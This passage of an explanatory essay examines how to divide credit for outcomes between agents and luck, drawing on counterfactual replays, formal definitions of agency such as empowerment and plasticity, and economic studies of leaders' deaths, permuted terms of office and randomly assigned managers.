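| Year one only | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.34 |

The figure of 0.96 arises because a town that holds back in year one has bad defences 60% of the time. The replay then matches the real history from that point on, and the town stays dry. The other 40% of the time it has good defences, spends, and stays dry with probability 0.9. The credit for each year's spending is the average of its contributions in the two orders:

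year one: ½ × [(1 − 0.96) + (0.10 − 0.34)] = −0.10

year two: ½ × [(1 − 0.10) + (0.96 − 0.34)] = 0.76

Under this method, the town gets slight blame for spending in year one, although spending doubles the chance of good defences. This is because its defences turned out badly, and the method assumes that without the spending they would have had a fresh 40% chance of being good. Someone might instead assume that whatever spoiled the defences, such as unstable ground, would have spoiled them anyway. The replays would then give 1, 0.10, 1 and 0.10, and the credit would be zero for year one and 0.90 for year two.

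No data could show which assumption is right, because they differ only in how a town's two potential outcomes pair up. Li and colleagues point out that their assumption restricts only how a model represents the environment, not the environment itself, and that it does not change which policy is best. It is therefore harmless in their work, training programs. But a mayor who wants to know how much credit the first year's spending deserves would be relying on a metaphysical commitment about unrealised outcomes.

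Li and colleagues' results also depend on the reference policy. In one of their simulated tasks, a program takes 13 steps to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Every step gets a fairly similar amount of credit when the program is compared with one that moves at random, but the steps after the door get almost none when it is compared with one that can already walk towards the goal. The method also needs a simulator that can replay each history, and no such simulator exists for a country.

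### When a software agent fails

Software can often be replayed exactly, so it allows a much cleaner test of these ideas. Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, studied programs that deal with payment problems in a simulated business. In a typical case, a customer's payment goes through but the network loses the message that confirms it. The program waits, hears nothing and closes the case, and the business loses money. Sharma splits the loss into three parts:

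- *Infrastructure.* The program's actual loss minus its loss in a replay where every message arrives.
- *Policy.* Its loss in that replay minus the loss of a reference program in the same conditions.
- *Residual.* The reference program's own loss.

As in Pan and Schölkopf's formula, the middle terms cancel, so the parts always add up to the total. Some parts can be negative, so they are not shares of the total. For example, one program shipped goods at the first sign of payment, and missing messages reduced its losses overall because they sometimes kept it from receiving a misleading sign.

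Some existing methods look for the cause of a failure by changing only the agent's own steps. Sharma built a simple version of these and tested it on 365 cases with deliberately planted message faults. It attributed all $114,383 of losses to the agent because its model included no other possible cause. Repairing one message at a time did better, but it failed in the 70 cases where either of two faults was enough to cause the loss. Neither fault was necessary in those cases, so a test of necessity would attribute the loss to neither. Shapley's method divides the loss between them.

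The size of the residual depends on the choice of reference program. Sharma acknowledges this limitation but did not test other references. One rule-based program lost an average of $213.60 per case, of which $160.40 was due to infrastructure, $21.80 to its policy and $31.40 to the residual, for which no one seems to be responsible. If a better reference program lost $10 less, the residual would fall to $21.40 and the policy part would rise to $31.80, so the rule-based program would look worse even though its behaviour had not changed. The programs in the study also followed fixed rules. A single replay would not be enough for agents based on language models, which may act differently each time.

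### Knowing how it ended

In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied agents of that kind, which had to find the files in a software project that needed changing to fix a reported problem. Developers often give another language model the whole record and ask it which step was to blame. He, Shi and colleagues had the same model judge the same 70 episodes with and without access to what happened after the step in question. With that access, it placed the blame later in 59 episodes and at the same point in 10. The average shift was more than half the length of the episode. Two other models shifted in the same direction on a smaller set of episodes.

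He and colleagues argue that this is a bias. To find out how a step changed the chance of success, a judge should hold fixed only what had happened before it. Later steps depend partly on the step itself and partly on how hard the task was, so a judge who takes them into account can blame the step for the task's difficulty. Similarly, in the flood example, someone who knows that the town's defences turned out badly may conclude that spending in year one was a mistake, although it was the better choice given what the council knew.

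The experiment shows that the verdicts depend on what the judge can see, but not that any particular verdict was wrong. To find the true effects, He and colleagues replayed episodes from 190 points, with 1,901 replays in total. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that none of the 190 estimated effects was statistically significant.

Whether knowing the outcome biases a judgement also depends on the question. For a town with bad defences in year two, spending raises the chance of staying dry by 0.40, and learning that the town stayed dry should not change that figure. But it should change the probability that the spending saved the town, which is between 0.4 and 0.5 before the result is known and between 0.8 and 1 once the town has stayed dry.

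## Where the agent ends and the environment begins

The skill-and-luck formula treats everything outside the agent as nature, so somebody has to decide what counts as the agent. For a program in a simulated game, the programmer has already decided. A president works with advisers, ministers and officials, and any of them could be counted as part of the agent or as part of nature.

### Moving the boundary moves the credit

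Suppose an economy grows by 3% in a year when the government passes a certain budget, and would have grown by 2% without it. A typical staff would have drafted this budget half of the time, and a typical president would have signed it 60% of the time if offered it. This staff drafted it and this president signed it. Before anyone acted, expected growth was 2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.3%. The draft raised this to 2.6%, and the signature raised it to 3%. With typical people as the reference, the 0.7 points above the starting value divide as follows:

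| Who counts as the agent | Credit to the agent (points) | Left to luck (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The president | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The staff | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| The president and the staff | 0.7 | 0 |

The physical effects are the same in every row. Passing the budget adds one point of growth, and an economist can measure that effect without deciding who the agent is. The boundary matters only when someone wants to credit an agent with part of the result.

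The same thing happens with machines. If the agent is a thermostat, its act is to close a switch, and a heater breakdown is an event in the environment. If the agent also includes the heater, its act is to warm the room, and the breakdown is the agent's own failure.

A test that identified the real agents would settle where an agent ends and its environment begins. Researchers have proposed several tests that rely only on what an experimenter could observe.

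### Predicting a system by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished between predicting what something will do from its physical properties, from what it is designed to do, and from the beliefs and desires it would make sense for it to have. He called the last the *intentional stance*. He held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, so we don't first have to establish that it has free will.

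MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. In their simplest example, a simulated mouse finds cheese on its left or right with equal probability and moves towards it 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a goal the mouse might have, such as getting the cheese.
2. For every level of success at this goal, find the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as not to build in further assumptions.
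3. Pick the level that best predicts the mouse, which here is moving towards the cheese 80% of the time.
4. Compare these predictions with random guessing, using the average logarithm of the probability that each assigns to what the mouse does.

score = (0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69. A mouse that moved at random would score zero, as would any system whose acts could not affect the cheese. Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it than reaching a hard one, so in a larger simulated world the best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and between 16.8 and 21.4 when the goal covered several.

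The score can be misleading because any deterministic policy gets the maximum if the goal can be about its own outputs. A language model, for example, could count as strongly pursuing the goal of writing whatever it writes. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them into different surroundings. In the budget example, the main difficulty is that someone must choose in advance which variables are the agent's decisions. An economist could calculate a score for the president, for the staff and for both together, but the scores would not show which of them to credit.

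### Changing what the acts lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive. The paper uses the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe to show why a test for agency can't consider only what a system actually does. The rock is well suited to stopping the water, but it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

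Their own mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. When it tries to move left or right, ice makes it slip the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the chances of getting it are:

moving right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

moving left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

An experimenter now changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, and gives the mouse many trials to learn this. The change swaps the two chances, and a mouse that starts moving left passes the test. To find the mouse's goal, the experimenter stops its position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then no longer responds to changes in the ice, its position was only a means to the cheese.

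These are ordinary experiments that don't require the mouse to be free. By the same test, the thermostat is not an agent, because it would go on switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Similarly, a clerk who mechanically applies a central bank's written rule is not acting as an agent, whereas a committee that would rewrite the rule if interest rates stopped affecting inflation is one.

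Kenton and colleagues describe cases that their procedure gets wrong. When a person and a robot assistant share a goal, it merges them into a single agent, so it would be little help in dividing credit between a president and a staff who both want growth. It also classifies an agent's decision as chance when that agent's policy affects its own payoff only by changing how a second agent chooses.

MacDermott and colleagues also object that the procedure needs someone to label certain variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms" that govern how other variables behave. Without these labels, the same causal model contains no agent, although nothing about the mouse has changed.

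### Empowerment and plasticity

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed a measure of how much an agent's acts can influence what it later observes, which they called *empowerment*. It uses entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. If A is the act and O is the observation that follows:

empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing A, of H(O) − H(O | A)

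H(O | A) is the uncertainty about the observation that remains once the act is known. The mouse on the ice has two acts. If it tries to go left and right equally often, it ends up on each side half of the time, so H(O) is 1. Someone who knows which way it tried to go is still uncertain, because it slips 25% of the time:

H(O | A) = −0.75 × log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 × log₂ 0.25 = 0.811

The difference is 0.189 bits. No other way of choosing gives more, so this is the mouse's empowerment. Without the ice it would be one bit, and if the mouse slipped half the time it would be zero.

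By the same formula, choosing between always and never spending on flood defences gives a town about 0.179 bits of empowerment. Empowerment measures how reliably different acts lead to different results, not how much the results matter, so the figure doesn't reflect that the town has far more at stake than the mouse. Empowerment is also a capacity that a president might have and never use, so a large value is no evidence that an agent produced a particular outcome.

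Over a longer period, an agent also responds to what it observes, and a measure of its influence has to separate the two directions. In 2011, Philippe Capdepuy did this with *directed information*:

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how much the acts so far help predict the next observation, for someone who already knows the earlier observations. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) swaps the roles of acts and observations to define *plasticity*, which is how much an agent's observations influence its acts. A system that does the same thing whatever happens has no plasticity. The paper also extends the formula to acts and observations from different periods.

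"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. In the paper's framework, an agent is a rule that turns the history so far into the next act, and an environment is a rule that turns it into the next observation. Swapping the words "act" and "observation" turns each definition into the other. When Alice and Bob play poker, for example, each is the other's environment, and the influence of Alice's bets on Bob's is both her empowerment and his plasticity.

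Abel and colleagues suggest that a system is an agent if and only if it has some empowerment and some plasticity. A thermostat in a house with changeable weather would then be an agent, although it fails Kenton's test. But the house would be one too, because its empowerment is the thermostat's plasticity and its plasticity is the thermostat's empowerment. The formulas don't distinguish agent from environment, so someone has to draw the boundary before using them to measure how much influence crosses it in each direction.

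Plasticity is always zero in an environment without chance, because the agent's past actions determine each observation, which therefore adds no information. When the environment is very random, reacting to noise counts as plasticity. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) shows how a program can maximise it. Given a choice between a room it could navigate freely and one where every move took it to a random square, the program went to the random room. In a simpler environment, the best policy reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment.

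### Whether agency depends on a frame

In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe Mr Jones, who waters his grass because watering makes it greener. They assume only that his decision could go either way, not that it is uncaused or unpredictable. If his sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, but he may still have some in a model that includes his walks around the garden.

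Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency in general. They start from four properties that the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009, and claim that each depends on a choice by the observer:

1. *A boundary.* An agent must be distinct from its surroundings. But when a person is using a stick, as in an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, the stick could count as part of the person or part of the world.
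2. *Being the source of its acts.* A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. But Kenton's test may find an agent when a model contains one set of variables and none when it contains another.
3. *A goal.* Every system with outputs behaves as if it had some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Separating meaningful goals from trivial ones takes a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
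4. *Adaptation.* A rule that turns on the heater below 18 degrees responds to the temperature, but the rule itself never changes. Whether this is adaptation depends on which changes count.

"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" argues that an agent must have a boundary separating it from its environment, originate its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behavior. Deciding whether a system meets each of these four conditions requires a choice, such as where to draw the boundary. The paper concludes that whether the system is an agent depends on the whole set of choices, which it calls a *reference frame*.

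Abel and colleagues argue convincingly that, for many systems, whether the system counts as an agent can depend on the frame. Their argument doesn't show that all frames are equally good or that every verdict depends on the frame. They describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, but also suggest that researchers might prefer the one that predicts or explains the most. They have not yet given a formal proof or a precise definition of a frame.

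A measurement can be relative to a frame without being arbitrary. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one velocity into the other. Credit for the budget is similar, since the president's 0.4 points and the staff's 0.3 add up to 0.7 for the administration. Nobody has offered a comparable rule for judgements about goals or adaptation, so the comparison with physics is much weaker there.

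Often the purpose of the question determines the boundary. A voter who can only keep or replace the whole administration needs 0.7, while a president considering replacing the staff needs 0.3. Once a researcher has stated the boundary and the reference policy, evidence can help answer the question. The researcher can leave out goals and adaptation, just as a farmer can ask how much of a harvest was due to the rain. Goals matter if "credit" means praise, because people seldom praise someone for causing a good result by accident.

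### Formal proposals from 2026

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) draws no boundary between the agent and the environment. It defines an agent as one complete set of values for the error terms in equations like Pearl's. In a model of smoking and cancer, the agent then includes the unlisted causes of the cancer as well as those of the smoking. This suits the paper's purpose of comparing how well a population would do if everyone followed one decision theory or another. This definition would not help the mayor of the flood town, because the rainfall would be part of the agent, leaving no separate luck to measure.

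Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, uses prediction to separate what a system causes from what the world causes. A small neural network predicts a signal with four channels, one of which its own acts alter. *Agency gain* is how much the prediction error falls when the act is known. Ye also trained networks to keep a readable record of whether they were acting. After Ye removed the training signal, the record stayed 94.9% accurate in a network whose own acts affected the predicted signal, but fell to 53.9% in a control network that received statistically similar acts from an outside source. Agency gain can identify the channel that the network influences, but Ye had to specify beforehand which of the network's outputs counted as an act.

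In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) object that definitions based on prediction do not explain what starts an act. A scientist can trace a movement back from the muscles to the motor cortex and then to earlier brain activity, without reaching an obvious place to stop. Ohmura and colleagues look for the starting point at a higher level of description, that of beliefs and desires. But a belief cannot change unless something in the brain changes too, so it seems unable to cause anything by itself.

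Ohmura and colleagues build the higher level from several functions of the physical state and add a sequence that determines how these functions combine. The sequence follows its own laws, and feedback moves the physical state towards whatever target the sequence sets. If they are right, where an act starts is a fact about the mechanism and does not depend on an observer's frame. However, a physical machine would have to store the sequence somewhere, so a critic could reply that a full description of the machine's parts would already include it. They also take the boundary between the system and its environment as given, so their proposal would not settle whether to include the staff in the system.

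### List's case that agents are real

List (2024), in *Decision theory presupposes free will*, rejects the idea that agency is only a useful way of describing things. He takes free will to require intentional agency, alternative possibilities to choose from, and causal control over the resulting acts. Physics mentions none of these, but it does not mention universities or economies either, and few people conclude that those are unreal. List thinks that the sciences of human behaviour are the right place to look, and his argument has four premises:

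1. We can explain and predict human behaviour reasonably well.
2. We can do so only by understanding people as agents who make choices.
3. Understanding them in this way assumes that they have free will.
4. If our best explanations cannot do without an assumption, we have provisional reason to believe it.

List supports the third premise with the way economists record choices. Suppose a person takes the apple when offered an apple, a banana and a coconut, and takes the banana when offered only the banana and the coconut. This normally means that the person picked one of several things they could have taken. If they could only ever have taken one, the record would instead be about options that the person, or the economist, falsely believed to exist. List accepts that someone might make this reading coherent, but he doubts that it would explain anything.

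A predictable agent can still have options. List does not drink alcohol, so his friends can predict what he will order in a bar, but he could still order a beer. Economists often say that people only behave *as if* they were choosing the best option. List replies that one can consistently treat everything unobservable, including gravity, as a useful fiction, but that it is unprincipled to do this for agency alone.

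Even if List is right about explaining choices, it doesn't follow that measuring their effects requires free will. Robins's formula removes the terms that describe how towns chose what to do, which are the terms that psychology would explain. When a lottery awards a subsidy, no one chooses the winner, so there is no choice to explain.

List's argument is stronger when the environment contains people who choose. Heckman's towns apply for the subsidy if they expect to gain from it, and Grossman's students enrol according to the fees they expect. On List's view, an economist who explains their behaviour this way assumes that the towns and students have real options. But an economist who regarded those options as a convenient fiction could use the same equations and data and would get the same estimate. List would have less reason to believe in free will if neuroscientists could explain behaviour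 without mentioning choices. But no data could settle his metaphysical disagreement with an economist who accepts the same explanations only "as if" they were true.

List also considers defining a person's options as whatever other people would choose in the same situation. He objects that this is circular, because two people are in the same situation only if they have the same options. The positivity condition for the flood towns avoids this circularity because it defines "the same situation" only as the same recorded history.

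Even if agents are real, an economist still has to decide which of them to credit. Beliefs and aims can explain what a president, a team of advisers or a whole government does. All three could be real agents, and the credit for the budget would still be 0.4, 0.3 or 0.7 points, depending on which one the economist chose.

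## Evidence from changes of leader

When a president dies in office, the country keeps its resources, its laws and most of its officials, but someone else makes the decisions. If growth then changes by more than usual, the difference between the two leaders may be the reason. An economist can make this comparison without first deciding who counts as part of the agent, because the comparison captures the effect of everything that changes along with the leader, including any ministers the successor replaces. The economist doesn't have to assume that leaders act freely either. The usual statistical model represents each leader by a single number, the amount he or she raises or lowers growth while in office.

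The timing of the change has to be unrelated to the other causes of growth, and most changes of leader fail this condition. American voters are more likely to re-elect a president during a boom, and coups are less common when growth is high. New leaders therefore often take over in bad years, and growth might have recovered under any leader.

### Deaths in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, looked for changes of leader that the economy had not caused. They collected data on more than 1,100 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, since an assassination may be a sign of trouble in the country, and kept the deaths from illness or accident. Heart disease was the most common cause. For 57 of these deaths, they had enough data to compare average economic growth in the five years before and the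 five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

Some of the changes were large. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year after his death. But growth often changes sharply from one half-decade to the next under the same leader, so Jones and Olken compared changes around deaths with changes at other times. In one test, they ranked the change around each death among all the other changes in that country. If leaders make no difference, every rank is equally likely, but if they do, the changes around deaths should tend to be among the largest rises or falls.

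In the other test, they compared the variance of the changes around deaths with the variance they would expect from ordinary fluctuations. The ratio, J, was 1.31. The size of the leaders' effect follows from this ratio, the number of years in each average (5) and the standard deviation of annual growth (6 percentage points), a measure of how much growth typically varies:

effect of leader quality = √((J − 1) × 6² / 5) = √(0.31 × 36 / 5) ≈ 1.5 points

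A leader one standard deviation better than average, and so better than about five in six leaders, would therefore add about 1.5 percentage points to growth every year. This assumes that a leader's quality stays the same while in office and is unrelated to the successor's. If leaders made no difference, results this extreme would occur about 6% of the time in the variance test and 2% in the ranking test.

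The effect came from autocracies. For the 29 autocrats, J was 1.62, which implies an effect of 2.1 points a year. For the 22 democratic leaders, it was 1.00, which is what ordinary fluctuations would produce. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest in countries without political parties.

Jones and Olken checked the timing in two ways. Growth in the previous year did not help predict when a leader would die, and they found no unusual changes when they pretended that each death had happened five or six years earlier.

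A more serious objection is that a sudden death may disrupt a government no matter who takes over. Berry and Fowler cite work by Timothy Besley and colleagues, who found that annual growth was 0.2 points lower on average in the five years after an unexpected change of leader. The average change should be zero if successors are on average as good as the leaders they replace. Berry and Fowler also simulated countries where all leaders were equally good but growth fell temporarily in every new leader's first year. A simplified version of the test based on deaths wrongly showed that leaders mattered.

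The simulation exaggerates the problem because the simplified test compared single years and included the year of the change. In the real data, growth rose by an average of 0.4 points after autocrats died, which is hard to explain by disruption. Jones and Olken also repeated their tests without the first two years after each death. The results for autocrats remained fairly strong, but the effect for all leaders together was no longer significant in the ranking test. Disruption is therefore a weak explanation for the autocrats' results but a more plausible one for part of the overall effect.

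### Shuffling terms of office

Berry and Fowler wanted a test that could use every change of leader instead of 57 deaths. It has four steps:

1. Predict each year's outcome from the average outcome under the leader of that year, and calculate how much of the variation these averages explain.
2. Shuffle the order of the leaders within each country, but keep the length of each leader's time in office.
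3. Repeat the first step with the shuffled leaders.
4. Do this many times, and count how often the shuffled leaders explain more than the real ones.

Their simplest case has two leaders and three periods. Leader A serves for the first two periods and leader B for the third, so the only other possible order puts B first. With some growth figures added, it looks like this:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Variation explained |
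|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 4% | 4% | 1% | |
| Real order | A | A | B | 100% |
| Shuffled order | B | A | A | 25% |

In the real order, the leaders' averages are 4% and 1%, which match every year. In the shuffled order, A's average is 2.5%, which is off by 1.5 points in both of A's years.

If the leaders were equally good, either order would be equally likely to fit better, so the result from one such country proves nothing. The probability of the real order fitting better by chance in all of ten such countries would be one in 1,024. The test is informative only when leaders serve for different lengths of time. If A and B had each served for two of the four years, swapping them would leave the averages unchanged. Berry and Fowler also assume that leaders affect outcomes only while in office, though a researcher could build a delay into the test.

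The shuffling matters because leaders can appear to explain much of an outcome they did not affect. In data on large American cities, the mayors' real terms of office explained 60.8% of the variation in employment growth, but randomly shuffled terms explained 60.6% on average. Some cities grow faster than others for decades, and good years tend to come together, so almost any division of the years into blocks will "explain" much of the variation. After Berry and Fowler subtracted each city's own average, the shuffled terms still explained 34%.

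They therefore estimated the leaders' share from the gap between the real and shuffled results. Some of their findings are:

| Leaders | Outcome | Leaders' estimated share | Probability of so good a fit if leaders were all alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders, all countries | Economic growth | 24% | 0.3% |
| In autocracies | Economic growth | 23% | 5% |
| In countries that changed system | Economic growth | 26% | 0.6% |
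| In democracies | Economic growth | 0% | 51% |
| US governors | Income | 16% | 24% |
| US governors | State revenue | 30% | under 0.1% |
| US governors | Property crime | 18% | 4% |
| US mayors | Employment | 7% | 43% |
| US mayors | Violent crime | 0% | 69% |
| Chief executives | Return on assets | 0% | 41% |
| Chief executives | Cash holdings | 22% | 3% |
| American football coaches (NFL) | Wins | 21% | 2% |
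| Basketball coaches (NBA) | Wins | 30% | under 0.1% |

These shares compare standard deviations, so 24% means that leaders' effects vary about a third as much as the other influences on growth. The simulations only covered shares up to 30%, so the true figure could be higher where the table gives 30%. Berry and Fowler calculate that a national leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 points to annual growth, almost the same as Jones and Olken found from deaths. Since the permutation test is much less sensitive to disruption, this agreement makes disruption a less likely explanation of Jones and Olken's result.

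The results for coaches are the most consistent. Across six professional and college competitions in four sports, with four outcomes each, 22 of the 24 effects were statistically significant. For chief executives, only one of nine effects was significant, and nine independent tests would produce at least one significant result 37% of the time even if chief executives made no difference. None of the six effects for mayors was significant. But the test often fails to detect shares as small as 5%, and it had less power for mayors than for most other leaders, so mayors may still have small effects.

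### When bad results bring dismissal

The permutation test can give misleading results if outcomes determine how long leaders stay in office. Berry and Fowler show this with a model in which leaders have no effect. Each term turns out well with probability p, voters dismiss any leader whose first term goes badly, and no leader may serve more than two terms.

Suppose p is 0.8. Most bad terms then belong to leaders who served only once, whose averages fit perfectly. Shuffling moves many of these bad terms into the records of two-term leaders, whose averages then fit badly. The real leaders explain 72% of the variation and the shuffled ones 56%, so the test finds an effect that does not exist. If p is 0.2, the real leaders explain 58% and the shuffled ones 83%, so the test would tend to miss a real effect. There is no bias when p is 0.5.

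To find out how much this matters in practice, Berry and Fowler measured how strongly results affect dismissals. About 19% of national leaders leave office each year, and a year of growth one standard deviation above average reduces that chance by only 2.4 percentage points. The average NFL coach has a 24% chance of losing the job each year, and a one standard deviation improvement in wins reduces it by 13 points. Berry and Fowler then simulated leaders who had no effect on results but faced these patterns of dismissal. A test that should give a false positive 5% of the time did so between 3% and 8.5% of the time. That error is too small to explain the results for coaches.

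Berry and Fowler used similar simulations to test whether Bill Belichick was merely lucky. In their data, he coached the New England Patriots for 17 seasons and had an exceptional record. In 10,000 simulated leagues where all coaches were equally good, a coach matched that record over 17 seasons only five times. But they could not distinguish any NFL coach from a lucky one from the first four seasons alone. They conclude that it will usually be hard to tell whether an elected leader who serves a single four-year term was good or lucky.

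### Crediting particular leaders

Easterly and Pennings estimated how much individual national leaders contributed to growth, and found that growth records provide little information about them. In their model, a country's growth in a given year, after removing region-wide changes, is the sum of the leader's effect, the country's usual growth and luck. The standard deviation of luck is about 5 points a year. For average luck over a typical six years in office, it falls to 5/√6, or about 2 points, which is still more than the 1.5 points by which leaders' effects vary.

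In simulations where leaders' true effects were known, estimating those effects from average growth in office gave a typical error of 3.2 points. Assuming that every leader was equally good gave an error of 1.5 points, so a voter who ignored the growth figures would have done better than one who relied on them. The best of the three methods reduced the error only to 1.3 points. It subtracts part of the country's growth under its other leaders, then moves the remainder most of the way towards zero. In the real data, an extra point of average growth adds about 0.17 points to a leader's estimated effect.

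Easterly and Pennings estimated how much each of 646 leaders who served for at least three years contributed to economic growth, and could not distinguish 602 of the estimates from zero. Seretse Khama of Botswana ranked first, contributing 3.25 percentage points a year to average growth of 9.6%. Lee Kuan Yew's contribution was also clearly positive, but Deng Xiaoping's was not, because China's growth is erratic and was also high under most of its other leaders. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon were among the 18 leaders with clearly negative estimates, partly because the method compares the United States with Europe, which was growing quickly at the time. Their estimates might have been much higher with a different reference policy.

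Most of these leaders did not leave office because of a random event, so Easterly and Pennings do not call their estimates causal. They found that growth one percentage point lower raises the chance of a change of leader by half a percentage point, but in simulations this made almost no difference to the method's accuracy. Crediting growth to the leader alone is a larger assumption. Emílio Médici, who led Brazil during its boom of the early 1970s, ranks eighth, although many people credit the boom to his finance minister, Delfim Netto.

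The studies disagree about democracies. Jones and Olken found no effect in the 22 deaths of democratic leaders they studied, and Berry and Fowler found none in 35 countries that were always democratic. Easterly and Pennings estimate that leaders' effects have a standard deviation of 1.35 points in autocracies and 1.04 points in democracies, a difference that is not statistically significant. Growth is also much steadier in democracies, which makes good and bad leaders easier to identify there. Democratic leaders make up 27% of the sample but 36% of those with clear effects. In a 2017 draft, Easterly and Pennings reported that leaders' effects could vary just as much in democracies as in autocracies, depending on the data and the method. In the version published in 2025, they write that leaders of non-democracies are "not much more likely" to stand out as good or bad.

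Part of the disagreement may come from definitions. Jones and Olken classified each country by its political system in the year before the death, whereas Easterly and Pennings counted a country as democratic only if its average democracy score over the whole period was high. Deaths may also be a poor way to detect differences between democratic leaders, because the successor is often a close colleague. When Franklin Roosevelt died in 1945, his vice-president, Truman, took over. There is fairly strong evidence that autocrats differ from one another, but it is still unclear whether democratic leaders do.

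### Assigning managers at random

An experimenter can use a lottery to make the choice of leader and its timing independent of everything else. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025, first released in 2024) did this in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* with 555 people at a laboratory in Essex. Each manager led four different teams in turn, each with two randomly assigned workers.

The teams had eight minutes to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems. A team's score was its lowest score on the three types, so doing very well on only one of them did not help. The manager decided who worked on what and could change this at any time. Only the manager could see the team's score, and it did not show which type of problem was lowest, so a good manager had to ask the workers how they were doing.

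Everyone had already taken tests on the same kinds of problems alone. Weidmann and colleagues could therefore separate managing from problem-solving:

team score = part due to the manager's own problem-solving + part due to the workers' + manager's contribution + chance

If a manager's teams keep scoring higher than their members' abilities predict, chance is an unlikely explanation. Four teams are too few to judge one manager precisely, so the researchers used all 728 teams in the experiment to measure how similar the results were among teams with the same manager. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised a team's score by 0.22 standard deviations. The manager's quality mattered about as much as the workers' combined problem-solving ability.

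The experiment also compared two policies for choosing managers. In 19 sessions managers were chosen by lottery, and in 20 the job went to those who had said they wanted it most. Teams whose managers had wanted the job scored 0.1 standard deviations lower. These managers tended to overestimate their social skills.

Outside the laboratory, Weidmann and colleagues followed managers who moved between the stores of a South American grocery chain. A manager one standard deviation better than average was associated with 25% higher sales, or $4.1 million a year per store. Unlike the laboratory experiment, this estimate depends on an assumption about how managers were assigned, because the chain did not move them at random. The estimate is too high if the chain sent its best managers to stores that were about to grow anyway.

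Assigning people to many teams is expensive. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested whether AI agents could replace human followers. *Measuring and Building Human Leadership in an AI World* (Orrell and Colard, 2025) describes the task, in which 249 people led teams whose members each held different pieces of the information needed to solve a problem. Leaders' performance with AI agents correlated at 0.81 with their causal effect on human teams, which the researchers had estimated by repeatedly assigning leaders to teams at random.

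### Leaders who matter and leaders who differ

Studies of leaders' deaths and permutation tests detect only differences between the people who actually reach office. If every candidate for an office would add two percentage points to growth, compared with leaving the office empty or giving it to a random member of the public, replacing one candidate with another would not change growth, and neither method would find an effect.

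Berry and Fowler suggest this may explain some of their null results. Democratic elections may filter out bad leaders more reliably than coups do, and large companies may hire chief executives who are all about equally good. If so, the null results give no reason to think a company would do just as well under a randomly chosen person. The managers in the laboratory lottery had not been filtered this way, which may be partly why differences between them were easy to detect.

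We also can't tell from a difference in outcomes between leaders which of their decisions caused it. Jones and Olken looked for changes in policy after leaders died. Inflation changed significantly after the deaths of autocrats, which suggests that their successors ran monetary policy differently. The evidence on government spending and trade was weak or mixed, and the tariff data covered only 16 of the 57 deaths. Jones and Olken found no unusual changes in armed conflict. Berry and Fowler found that governors differ in how much revenue they raise, but not clearly in how fast incomes grow. The governors' parties did not explain the differences in revenue.

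The managers' experiment came closer to identifying what good leaders do, because the researchers could watch managers work. Good managers made about half as many mistakes in monitoring their teams as other managers. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how much each manager monitored, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the effect of the manager than for the effect of the monitoring.

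National leaders usually change many things at once. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised private land and ruled a one-party state during a guerrilla war. After he died in a plane crash in 1986, his successor, Joaquim Chissano, moved towards free markets, multi-party elections and peace with the rebels, and growth averaged 2.4% a year. An economist can use the timing of the crash to argue that the change of leader mattered, but not to separate the effects of free markets, elections and peace.

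## Evidence about long-run outcomes

Studies of leaders compare growth over five years or a term of office, but people often make claims about much longer periods, for example that a decision in the 1940s made a country rich today. Over decades, many other events also affect the outcome. A decision can also change almost everything that follows without making any particular result more likely.

### Changing the future and steering it

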